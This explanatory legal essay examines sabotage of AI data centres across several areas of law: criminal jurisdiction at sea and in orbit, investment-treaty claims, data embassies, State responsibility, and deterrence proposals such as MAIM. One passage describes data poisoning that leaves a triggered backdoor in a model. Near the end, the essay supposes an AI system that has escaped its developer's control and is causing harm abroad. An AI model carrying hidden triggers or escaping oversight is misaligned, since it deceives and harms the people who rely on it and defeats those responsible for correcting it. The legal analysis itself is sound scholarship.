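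American prosecutors can also use section 1030, the computer offence, against anyone who sends malware to an orbital server that American customers use. Another option is section 1363, which punishes wilful damage to property within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction" of the United States. Since 1981 that jurisdiction has included American-registered vehicles designed for flight or navigation in space. Under the definition, a flight begins when the doors close after people board, so the definition fits a shuttle much better than a server with no crew.

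Britain has no offence specific to satellites, but the sabotage offence in the National Security Act 2023 covers any asset anywhere, including in orbit. If no foreign power is behind the act, a prosecutor could charge someone who jams a satellite from British soil with deliberate interference with wireless telegraphy, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. In Germany, the offence of computer sabotage would probably apply if the attacker acted in Germany or the service failed there.

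### Three attacks compared

Suppose one saboteur rams a ship into a moored, Panama-registered data centre 50 nautical miles off Portugal, another cuts the cable between a seabed module and the Portuguese coast, also 50 nautical miles out, and a third disables an American-registered server in orbit.

| | Ramming the barge | Cutting the module's cable | Disabling the orbital server |
|---|---|---|---|
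| Criminal law that can apply | Portugal's, Panama's, and that of the attacking ship's flag State | Portugal's and the flag State's | That of the United States and of the State where the attacker acted |
| Who can stop the attacker | The flag State; Portugal in hot pursuit; any State if it is piracy | The flag State; Portugal, arguably, in hot pursuit | Police wherever he is on Earth |
| Treaty duty to prosecute or extradite | Yes, if the damage endangers the barge | Normally none | None, unless he used malware |
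| His best defence | It was an accident | It was an accident | Nobody can prove that he did it |

The saboteur's own State may also be able to try him in all three cases, if its law covers acts abroad.

If the captain persuades a court that he misjudged a turn, the ramming is a collision under Article 97, and Portugal can't try him. On the Helsinki Court of Appeal's reading, deliberate ramming is not an incident of navigation, so Article 97 does not cover it. If campaigners rammed the barge from a private ship, it could be piracy, because the barge is a ship and the rules on piracy apply in the economic zone. The same attack on a platform fixed to the seabed with piles could not be piracy. An owner who fixes the data centre to the seabed therefore gains the protection of the protocol on fixed platforms but loses that of the piracy rules, and piracy is the only crime here for which any navy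 may make an arrest.

Portugal has a stronger claim to jurisdiction over the module's cable than Finland had over the cables that the *Eagle S* broke. Article 79 of the Law of the Sea Convention preserves the coastal State's jurisdiction over cables used to operate installations under its jurisdiction. Portugal could therefore argue that cutting the cable breaks a law that applies on its shelf, which is enough to start a hot pursuit. However, the safety zone covers only the last 500 metres of the cable, and ships may pass freely over the remaining 90 kilometres or so. The protocol doesn't help, because cutting the module's power shuts it down but doesn't endanger it.

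The person who disables the orbital server is the easiest of the three to arrest, if anyone can identify him, because he is almost certainly on land. He also doesn't need to attack anything in space, because orbital servers depend on ground stations. In February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's network in Europe without harming the satellite. If a saboteur burns down an aerial in Norway, Norwegian police can arrest him for arson without relying on the law of outer space.

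## What a host State owes to foreign-owned data centres

A convicted saboteur rarely has the money to pay for a new data centre. A State that destroys one in wartime is unlikely to pay either. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, cites a 1923 arbitration over a British company's telegraph cables, which the US Navy had cut during the war with Spain in 1898. The tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war and awarded nothing. But many AI facilities are foreign-owned, and their owners may have a claim against the country where the facilities are located, the *host State*, for failing to protect them.

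### Full protection and security

More than 2,600 investment treaties are in force, most of them between two States. Each State promises to treat investors from the other in certain ways, and usually allows them to bring claims directly to international arbitration. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. One common promise is *full protection and security*, a duty to protect the investment from physical harm, including harm by people with no connection to the State.

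Tribunals treat the duty to provide "full protection and security" as one of due diligence. The State must take the steps that a well-run government could reasonably be expected to take in the circumstances, but it does not guarantee that they will work. Tribunals may also take the State's resources into account. In *Pantechniki v Albania* (2009), the arbitrator reasoned that a powerful State could readily control disorder that would overwhelm a poor and fragile one. Whether the duty extends to malware is less settled, because some tribunals have confined it to physical security.

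A claimant needs a nationality and an investment that the treaty covers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide, *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), explains that many treaties cover shares, loans, land rights and permits as well as buildings, and that some protect indirect owners and lenders. A bank that only rents computing capacity would struggle to show that it has invested in the data centre.

The American company with the server hall in Lisbon has a more basic problem, because the United States and Portugal have no investment treaty. It could own the hall through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with Portugal, but it would have to arrange this before a dispute was foreseeable, because tribunals may treat a later reorganisation as an abuse of process. Some treaties also exclude companies that do no real business in the country where they are incorporated.

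The usual remedy is damages. Courts in every ICSID member State must enforce an ICSID award as if it were a final domestic judgment, without reviewing whether the award was correct. A State's embassies and other official property remain immune from seizure, so an investor may have to search for commercial assets to seize. According to Quinn Emanuel, an ICSID study of awards up to 2021 found that States paid voluntarily or settled in about 90% of the damages cases with a known outcome.

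### The shrimp farm in Sri Lanka

The first ICSID case brought solely under a treaty concerned a shrimp farm near Batticaloa, in eastern Sri Lanka. A Hong Kong company, AAPL, owned part of the farm and relied on Britain's treaty with Sri Lanka, which then covered Hong Kong. On 28 January 1987, Sri Lankan security forces launched an operation against Tamil Tiger rebels in the area. By the time the forces let the owners return, the farm was in ruins. AAPL accused the forces of destroying it and killing 21 of the staff. The government blamed the rebels and said they had been using the farm as a base.

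In *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (1990), an ICSID tribunal rejected AAPL's argument that "full protection and security" made Sri Lanka strictly liable for the damage, whoever had caused it. The tribunal found no earlier case in which such words had amounted to a guarantee, and noted that strict liability would make the treaty's separate clause on war losses redundant.

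AAPL also relied on that clause, which required compensation if government forces destroyed property outside combat and without necessity. The tribunal could not establish who had destroyed the farm, and it classed the operation as combat, so this claim failed too.

Sri Lanka nevertheless lost because it had not acted diligently. The farm's managing director had repeatedly told senior officers that the company would remove any employee they distrusted. On 17 January he met the officer coordinating security in the area, who raised no concerns. The tribunal held that the government should have asked the company to remove suspects from the farm before sending in troops. It also noted that the forces had controlled the site for two weeks afterwards, yet the government produced no investigation into what had happened there.

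AAPL claimed about $8 million and received $460,000, according to UNCTAD's *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, a case record from the UN's trade and development body. The tribunal refused to award compensation for future profits because the farm had barely begun to sell shrimp. An AI company that loses a data centre before it opens could face the same objection. It might recover what it spent on the building and equipment, but not its expected profits.

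In a dissent published by italaw, Samuel Asante, one of the three arbitrators, wrote that the majority had not appreciated how grave the emergency was. The majority's reasoning on causation is also weak. Removing a few employees might have saved lives, but it is hard to be confident that it would have saved the buildings, because nobody knew who had destroyed them.

### Thirteen attacks on a pipeline

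The pipeline in the Ampal case is a closer parallel to a data centre. It carried Egyptian gas across North Sinai to a plant owned by EMG, which sent the gas on to Israel. The police fled the area after the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak began in January 2011, and saboteurs attacked the pipeline 13 times between February 2011 and April 2012. American shareholders in EMG brought a claim under the treaty between the United States and Egypt.

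The ICSID tribunal in *Ampal-American Israel v. Egypt* (2017) relied for its facts on the findings of another tribunal, which had heard EMG's contract dispute. The pipeline was 192 kilometres long but had only about 15 above-ground stations, each about 25 metres square. In the first attack, four masked men locked four guards in a car and set off two explosives. There was no sign that the guards had resisted. A bomb at another station failed to explode in March, and a third station blew up in April.

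The military authorities then told the State gas companies to improve the fences, lighting and cameras. The companies paid the army's engineering service about three million Egyptian pounds for security, but there was no evidence that they bought the cameras. In July, a lone guard at another station let four armed men in and called for help at 1.20 a.m. The message reached an army unit whose commander was absent, and his soldiers replied that they could do nothing. The station exploded about 40 minutes after the call.

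EMG protected its own plant in the same region with nine sentry towers and 50 armed guards hired from the Interior Ministry. The guards quickly repelled the only attack on it. This weakened Egypt's case because it suggested that a fixed site in North Sinai could be protected even during the disorder.

The tribunal held that Egypt could not have prevented the first four attacks but failed in its duty after that, according to Globes' *Arbitrator rules Egypt must compensate EMG*. It also held Egypt liable for expropriating a tax licence and the gas contract, as the law firm CMS reports in *Due diligence and proportionality under scrutiny in latest ICSID liability finding*. Globes put the claim at up to $174 million, but the 2017 decision left the amount of compensation to a later award.

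The tribunal let the shareholders claim for the lost value of their shares, even though EMG, rather than the shareholders, had signed the gas contract. It also held them to the findings in EMG's earlier case, and made one of them drop part of an overlapping claim elsewhere. Investors in a data centre can therefore bring their own claims, but they can't collect twice for the same loss or reargue factual points that the company has already lost.

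Critics thought the decision was too harsh. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *ICSID Arbitrators Turn Investment Treaty into Insurance Policy Against Terrorism* (2017) objected that it had turned a right to normal police protection into absolute liability. Egypt was in the middle of a revolution, and its peace settlement with Israel limited the troops it could keep in that part of Sinai. A later post on the CILJ Blog disputes a similar criticism. The charge of absolute liability seems overstated, because the tribunal excused Egypt for four attacks. The complaint that the tribunal gave too little weight to the revolution is harder to dismiss.

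### When failure to prevent sabotage becomes a breach

In both cases the State lost because it had been warned of the danger and did not take practical steps to reduce it. Neither tribunal expected the State to foresee everything. A single arson attack by a stranger on a foreign-owned data centre would therefore rarely put the host State in breach. The owner would have a much better claim if the police ignored a credible threat, or if they did nothing after the first fire and the arsonists came back.

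The owner would still have to show what the State could reasonably have done. Egypt's position was unusually weak because its own companies ran the pipeline and were responsible for guarding it. The tribunal treated their conduct as Egypt's, and IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds Egypt in breach of several provisions* (2017) describes this as the first issue it had to decide. A data centre's owner normally hires its own guards, while the State polices the area, passes on warnings and responds to calls. A substation outside the fence that belongs to a State electricity company is closer to the Egyptian case. If saboteurs had already caused two blackouts there and the company had left the gate unrepaired, the data centre's owner could argue that the State was responsible for a third.

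### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War*, by the law lecturer Angelica Rutherford, finds that Amazon has no substantive treaty protection in the Emirates. The United States and the Emirates have no investment treaty. Their 2004 agreement on developing trade and investment contains no commitments on how a host State will treat or protect investors.

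This conclusion assumes that the investor is the American company. If Amazon holds the buildings through a subsidiary in, for example, Britain, which does have a treaty with the Emirates, the subsidiary might be able to claim. General international law also requires the Emirates to use due diligence to protect foreign property, as the AAPL tribunal accepted for investors without a treaty. But Amazon could not enforce that duty itself. The US government would have to bring the claim, normally after Amazon had tried the local courts, and Washington has little reason to pursue a friendly government over an Iranian attack.

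Bahrain has had an investment treaty with the United States since 2001. Article 4 is a *war-loss clause*, which many treaties contain in some form. It requires Bahrain to pay if its own forces requisition an investment, or destroy one when the situation did not require it. For other war losses, Bahrain need only treat American investors as well as it treats its own investors and those from third countries. Rutherford concludes that Bahrain does not have to compensate Amazon for the Iranian strike, but that if it compensates local companies in a similar position, it must do the same for Amazon.

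She does not test Article 2 of the treaty, which separately promises full protection and security. On the AAPL tribunal's reasoning, a war-loss clause does not excuse a State that failed to exercise due diligence, so Amazon could still bring a claim under Article 2. The result would depend on how the damage happened:

| What happens to the hall in Bahrain | What Bahrain owes under the treaty |
|---|---|
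| An Iranian drone hits it although Bahrain took reasonable precautions | Equal treatment in any compensation scheme, but no compensation as of right |
| An Iranian drone hits it after Bahrain ignored a warning that it could have acted on | Probably compensation for the loss that its inaction caused |
| Bahraini forces take it over for their own use | Restitution or compensation |
| A Bahraini missile aimed at a drone falls on it | Compensation only if the situation did not require the destruction |

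On the known facts, a claim over the March strike looks weak. Abuwasel describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, so they resemble the early pipeline attacks that Egypt could not have prevented. The attacker was also a State with military drones, which are harder to stop than a few men with a bomb. Bahrain had to divide its air defences among bases, cities and power stations, and arbitrators would be reluctant to rule that it should have put a data centre first.

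A claim over a later strike could be stronger, because Bahrain would have had a warning. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the earlier strike, Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of facilities in the region as suitable targets, including American companies' data centres. Amazon could then reasonably ask what Bahrain had done to share intelligence, coordinate emergency services or protect the power supply. Hickey and colleagues warn that treaty exceptions for essential security may limit what companies can recover during fighting. Such an exception would more easily cover a government decision to close the site or take its electricity than a failure to pass on a warning.

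### Data embassies

A government that stores its data abroad can negotiate stronger protection than an investor gets. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for a *data embassy*, a set of Estonian servers in a data centre that belongs to the Luxembourg government. Estonia keeps copies of essential records there, including its land, population and company registers, so that the State can keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disables its systems at home.

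The agreement makes the premises *inviolable*, which means that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg's police and courts may not search or seize the equipment or the data. The server room remains Luxembourg territory, just as an embassy's site remains the territory of its host State. The two governments drew on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations but needed a separate agreement, because the Convention protects diplomatic missions and the server room has no diplomatic staff.

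Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial computing. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until May. The law does not appear to have passed since. The draft provides for three kinds of hub:

- A *private hub* is a data centre that a foreign government uses for itself, with privileges and immunities set out in an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
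- An *extended hub* is one that a company operates under the foreign country's law, again with an agreement between the two governments.
- A *virtual hub* is an ordinary provider's data centre in which customers' data comes under the law of a designated foreign country, whose courts could make orders about it.

An American AI company could therefore run models in Riyadh with less fear that Saudi officials would demand its customers' data. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law with a similar purpose, which applies foreign law to data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centres.

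These protections do not prevent sabotage. Inviolability restrains the host's police, judges and tax collectors, but an arsonist already has no right to enter the building, and a hostile third State is not a party to the agreement. The Vienna Convention does require the host to take all appropriate steps to protect an embassy from intrusion and damage. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had broken this duty by doing nothing when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. A data embassy agreement can include the same duty, but it would require the host only to be diligent, not to guarantee the building's safety.

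Inviolability can slow an investigation, because Luxembourg's detectives would normally need Estonia's permission to examine the servers after an attack. But it could also help with prosecution. The Terrorist Bombings Convention lets a State claim jurisdiction over attacks on its government facilities abroad, and a data embassy is easier to classify as a government facility than a commercial data hall where a ministry rents space.

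Estonia's real protection is the second copy, because an attacker would have to destroy servers in two countries to erase the land register. An AI company can also keep a second copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), but if a bomb destroys its accelerators, it may have nothing to run the model on.

### What contracts and insurance leave uncovered

A company without a treaty claim has to rely on its contracts and insurance. If a ministry in the host country is a customer, its contract may require it to keep paying or to cover some losses. A State body is bound by its commercial contracts like any other party, although immunity can make a judgment hard to enforce (Hickey et al.). Few such contracts are likely to make the customer pay for a building destroyed by a third party.

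The operator also has contracts with its own customers, which usually excuse a party that can't perform because of *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond its control. Abuwasel describes a 2017 case in which the Dubai courts applied this narrowly. An aviation company had cancelled a charter flight after the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace. The courts held that the company had promised a result, not just reasonable efforts, and that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should expect disruption. The contract ended, and the company bore the loss. Abuwasel expects regional courts to treat cloud providers the same way unless their contracts explicitly cover military disruption.

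To win against the host State, the operator has to argue that the attack was foreseeable and that the government should have acted. But it may have to argue that the same attack was unforeseeable if it wants to rely on a general force majeure clause against its customers. A clause that lists war and sabotage by name avoids this conflict, because the operator then doesn't have to prove that the attack was unforeseeable.

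Customers may recover very little, because cloud contracts commonly limit them to a credit against future bills, even when the customer is a bank that couldn't process payments for a week. Some also lose data, because laws that require certain records to stay in the country can prevent them from keeping a backup abroad. Abuwasel warns that moving the data out in an emergency may break those laws.

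Standard property and business-interruption policies often exclude war. Owners can buy separate cover for war and political violence, but Abuwasel says it is complex and that underwriters contest it heavily. As with cargo insurance, cover can depend on who the saboteur was and why they acted, so if an owner has separate insurers for property and war risks, each may argue that the other should pay.

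## Sabotage by a State in peacetime

An owner brings an investment claim against the government that failed to stop an attack. If another government ordered the attack, it has probably broken international law, whether or not anyone can prosecute the people it sent. Under international law, a State may not violate another State's sovereignty, intervene in its affairs or use force against it. These rules have different thresholds, and how the victim State may respond depends on which threshold the attack crossed.

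### Sovereignty, intervention and force

The rule on *sovereignty* is the easiest to break. A State's agents may not cause damage or exercise official power on another State's territory without that State's consent. If Ruritanian intelligence officers set fire to the American company's server hall in Lisbon, Ruritania has violated Portugal's sovereignty, even if the fire is small. The company's nationality makes no difference, because the rule protects the State that governs the territory.

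*Intervention* also requires coercion. The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. A State may not coerce another over matters that each State is free to decide, such as its economic system and foreign policy. If Ruritania burned the hall to make Portugal drop its export controls on chips, that would be intervention. The answer is less clear if Ruritania only wanted its own AI companies to catch up, because Portugal would still be free to choose its own policies.

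In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider a similar case, whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think the answer depends on the intended outcome, and that the operation may amount to intervention if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a choice that international law protects. They admit that there is very little State practice to go on.

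*Force* has the highest threshold of the three. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids States to use or threaten it. Blowing up a data centre is force, as were the United States' attacks on ports and oil installations, according to the Court in *Nicaragua*. Most lawyers judge malware by whether its consequences resemble those of a physical attack. The best-known possible example is Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers regard it as force but that no State has said so. Malware that ruined thousands of accelerators by overheating them would probably cross the threshold, but malware that made them shut down safely for a day probably would not.

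Governments have failed to agree on a clearer rule for when a cyber operation amounts to force. According to an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper The National (2026), a UN working group spent five years negotiating a report on cyber operations, which it finished in July 2025. The draft had a sentence on this question, but the group removed it after objections.

### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

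Nobody disputes that sovereignty forbids foreign agents to burn down a building. The dispute is about operations over a network, when the agents never leave home. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three camps:

- France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that any unauthorised access by a State to computer systems on another State's territory is a breach, even if it does no harm.
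- Most Western governments accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. They follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts hosted by a NATO-accredited centre.
- Britain and the United States want more freedom to operate. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule for cyber operations and relies on a broad reading of non-intervention. The United States said in 2021 that cyber operations may break international law "in certain circumstances", without committing itself to a rule.

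The British and American positions suit countries with strong intelligence services, because a strict rule would outlaw much of what Britain's GCHQ and America's National Security Agency do in foreign networks. But both countries now have AI infrastructure that foreign services would like to enter.

Suppose Ruritanian hackers switch off the cooling in a commercial data hall in Manchester, and the servers shut down safely but stay idle for a week. France would consider this a breach of international law from the moment the hackers got in. The *Tallinn Manual* would also treat it as a breach, but because the hall stopped working. Britain would have to show coercion. Its Attorney General argued in 2022 that disrupting energy supplies, medical care or economic stability could be coercive, but shutting down a hall that only trains models doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Britain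 can't take countermeasures unless it can identify a breach.

Data poisoning, the corruption of data used to train a model, is hard to classify even under the *Tallinn Manual*. Kurosaki cites research showing that for as little as $60 an attacker could have poisoned part of the data behind major models. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so for months or years the owner may be unable to prove any loss of functionality. Stealing a model's weights isn't sabotage, but it raises the same problem because the owner's system keeps working.

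Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving towards the French view. That may be premature, since he accepts that custom isn't decided by majority vote, and States with large cyber services have kept breaking into foreign networks. He answers that a State which denies an intrusion, as China usually does, leaves the rule intact, but this only shows that such denials don't weaken an existing rule. The American position also seems to have fewer drawbacks than the British one, because the United States has never rejected the rule and could still call the next intrusion a breach of sovereignty, although other governments would then cite its own statements against it.

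### The UN norms on critical infrastructure

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for State behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a State should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain designated its data centres as critical in 2024, so the norm covers them, at least in Britain's view.

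The norms don't bind anyone, because the governments that negotiated them described them as voluntary. The UN General Assembly called on all States to follow them, but such a resolution is a recommendation. The wording on infrastructure is also circular. It covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so the victim must first show that some other rule forbids the attack. The wording also doesn't cover arson or explosives.

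The 2025 report reaffirmed the existing framework without adding anything, according to The National. But the gap between the voluntary norms and binding law may be narrower than it looks, because more than 100 States have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations. If enough of them treat an attack on a data centre as unlawful and act accordingly, a binding rule could develop.

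### When the saboteur's act is the State's

A State is responsible for what its own officials do, including intelligence officers who exceed their orders. Most governments and courts treat the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) as the standard statement of the law. Under Article 8, a State is responsible for what private people do only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A State also becomes responsible if it later adopts the act as its own.

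The *Nicaragua* judgment shows how demanding the control test is. In 1983 and 1984, Latin American operatives whom the CIA paid and directed blew up an undersea oil pipeline, set fire to fuel tanks and mined harbours. The Court held the United States responsible for these attacks because American personnel had planned and directed them. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' crimes against civilians, even though the United States had funded, trained and equipped the contras. The Court said that even choosing the contras' targets would not be enough, because the test required *effective control* of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. The United States was responsible only for its own help to the contras, since arming and training them broke the ban on force and funding them was unlawful intervention.

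In 1999 an international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected it for State responsibility in 2007.

If a Ruritanian intelligence officer messages a petty criminal telling him to burn a particular hall and he does so, the fire is Ruritania's act because he followed its instruction, even if he doesn't know who is paying him. If Ruritania funds a group that opposes AI and chooses its own targets, a fire the group sets is probably not Ruritania's act, though the funding may be intervention. The British sabotage offence requires a weaker link to the state, because funding the conduct can satisfy its foreign-power condition. An English jury could therefore convict someone of sabotage for a foreign power that isn't responsible for the damage in international law.

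Proving that a State was responsible for sabotage can take decades. In July 1916, when the United States was still neutral in the First World War, German agents blew up the Black Tom munitions depot in New York harbour. A German-American claims commission dismissed the case in 1930 for lack of proof. It reopened the case after evidence of fraud and held Germany responsible in 1939. West Germany made the last payment in 1979. The damage to the Baltic cables has led to trials of sailors but no proven case against a State.

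### Due diligence between States

A victim who can't show that a State controlled the saboteurs may still be able to hold it responsible by showing that it knew about them. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had warned no one. The Court said that no State may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States.

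This is a duty of due diligence, like the one a host State owes investors, but it falls on the State from whose territory the attack comes. That State breaches the duty only if it knew about the attack. The Court refused to presume that a government knows about everything on its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the site.

If Portugal gives the Ruritanian police the names and addresses of hackers who are attacking the Lisbon hall, and the police do nothing, Ruritania has probably broken this duty. Portugal's case is weak if it can show only that the traffic came from Ruritanian servers, so giving a specific warning helps the victim's legal position as well as its security. But some governments doubt that due diligence binds States in cyber operations, and in the UN norms of 2015 it is only something States "should" do.

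The Court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions, partly to secure the mines as evidence. A government that suspects Ruritania therefore can't send agents there to seize the attackers' computers, even as evidence. Albania did not settle the compensation it owed, about £844,000, until the 1990s.

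### The *Rainbow Warrior*

Prosecuting the saboteurs doesn't prevent a claim against the State that sent them. The best example is the sinking of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour on 10 July 1985, using two bombs. The ship was about to sail in protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. A photographer, Fernando Pereira, drowned.

The New Zealand police quickly arrested two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who were posing as a Swiss couple. France denied involvement until September, when its prime minister admitted that the secret service had acted on orders. The French government argued that agents who had followed orders should not be punished once the State had accepted responsibility. New Zealand still prosecuted them. They pleaded guilty to manslaughter and wilful damage, and in November a judge sentenced them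 to ten years in prison.

New Zealand pursued its claim against France separately. After France began to obstruct New Zealand's exports, the two governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, for a binding ruling. In July 1986 he ordered France to apologise, pay $7 million and stop obstructing the trade. He also ordered New Zealand to transfer the agents to a French military base on the Pacific atoll of Hao for three years. France also compensated Pereira's family, and in 1987 arbitrators awarded Greenpeace about $8 million.

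France brought both agents home early, Mafart for medical treatment and Prieur because she was pregnant and her father was dying. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal held that France had broken the agreement. It did not order the agents back to Hao, because the three years had already ended, but it recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

New Zealand was able to convict two French agents because it caught them on its own soil, and it got compensation because France admitted what it had done. A State whose data centre is sabotaged will seldom have both advantages. In the Nord Stream case, German courts have a suspect, but Ukraine denies any involvement. The French agents' transfer also shows that a settlement between governments can cut a criminal sentence short. If Ruritania's officers burned a data hall in Lisbon and Portugal caught them,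 Ruritania might well offer compensation to get them back.

### What the victim may do

The safest response is *retorsion*, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions that no treaty forbids. The victim State doesn't need to prove a breach first.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed in response to another State's breach. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the victim may direct it only against the responsible State and only to make that State stop or pay compensation. The victim must ask the State to do so and give notice, though it can act at once if its rights need urgent protection. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it can't involve force. Portugal could suspend a trade agreement with Ruritania or disable the servers that the hackers were using, but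 it couldn't burn down a Ruritanian data centre.

The law is unsettled on whether allies may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that the United States could not take forcible countermeasures in response to Nicaragua's alleged breaches against El Salvador. Estonia has argued that States should be able to take non-forcible countermeasures to help each other. Kurosaki writes that allies must agree that an attack broke the law before they can jointly go beyond sanctions.

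The plea of *necessity*, which a coastal State might use to justify boarding a foreign ship, doesn't require the victim State to know who is responsible. This makes it useful during a cyberattack from an unknown source. But the response must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another State's essential interests. Necessity also can't excuse the use of force.

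Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a State may use force in *self-defence* if an "armed attack" occurs. The *Nicaragua* judgment limits armed attacks to the gravest forms of force. A bombing that destroyed a large data centre and killed its staff would probably qualify, but it is uncertain whether a night-time fire in an empty hall would. The United States rejects this threshold and claims that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence, so it might respond with force to an attack on a data centre when another State would not. On either view, the response must be necessary and proportionate, and the State must report it to the Security Council. Once an isolated attack is over, bombing the attacker in return looks more like a reprisal, which is unlawful.

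### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One influential proposal would make sabotage a permanent part of relations between the great powers. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They argued that a State which alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, could dominate all others. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage a State's AI projects before it reached that point, and the fear of sabotage would deter all States from racing to build superintelligence.

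They presented this as a description of how States will behave and as something governments should make more stable. Part of their plan is an escalation ladder, so that a rival can see each threat coming. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the ladder from cyberattacks all the way to nuclear weapons. In general terms, and leaving out the nuclear rungs, the legal position is this:

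| Rung | Rules the saboteur breaks | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a rival's project | On the French and African Union view, sovereignty; on most other views, probably none | Usually none needed |
| Covert cyber sabotage of training | Sovereignty, if systems stop working properly; perhaps non-intervention | Countermeasure if the rival broke a rule first; necessity in an extreme case |
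| Open cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply | Sovereignty and non-intervention; also the ban on force if the damage resembles that of a bombing | The same, unless the attack amounts to force; then only self-defence |
| Physical sabotage by agents | Sovereignty, and usually the ban on force | Self-defence, if it amounts to force |
| Missile or air strike | The ban on force | Self-defence, or authorisation by the Security Council |

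Almost every legal justification for sabotaging a rival's AI project is hard to use because the rival hasn't broken any rule. No treaty forbids a State or a company to build superintelligence. Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development from the American side and conclude that it is extremely unlikely to count as force or an imminent armed attack, and that in most cases it isn't intervention either. The United States therefore can't invoke self-defence, and normally can't take countermeasures. Corn and Jensen still think that carefully designed sabotage below the level of force could be lawful, because no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such.

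A secret operation that merely slows a rival down may not be coercive, but under MAIM the sabotage is also a signal meant to make the rival change its policy, which is much closer to intervention. Openly threatening the more severe attacks creates a further problem, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A State that threatens to bomb a data centre because of what is being trained there would find it harder to claim self-defence than a nuclear power, which can say that it threatens force only in response to an attack.

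If China sabotaged the American company's hall in Lisbon, it would violate Portugal's sovereignty because the hardware is there, and a grievance against the United States would not justify the violation.

The legal case for sabotage is strongest when an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is doing serious damage abroad, while the State where it runs does nothing. That State might be breaching its duty of due diligence, so a victim State could disable the system remotely as a countermeasure or plead necessity. This would be an emergency response to harm already happening, which is a much narrower purpose than deterring a rival from taking the lead.

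### The strike on Osirak

Israel put a similar argument to the United Nations in 1981. On 7 June its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel said Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later could spread radiation over the city.

In Resolution 487 of 19 June, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States could have vetoed the resolution but voted for it, and the US ambassador explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq never received compensation.

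The traditional test of imminence is stricter than Israel's argument. It requires a need for self-defence that is instant and overwhelming, and dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. An unfinished reactor did not meet this test, and an unfinished AI model is further from being a weapon. The model may have thousands of civilian uses, and no one knows in advance what it will be able to do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that even a State with human-level AI would have to turn it into military or economic power, and might fail.

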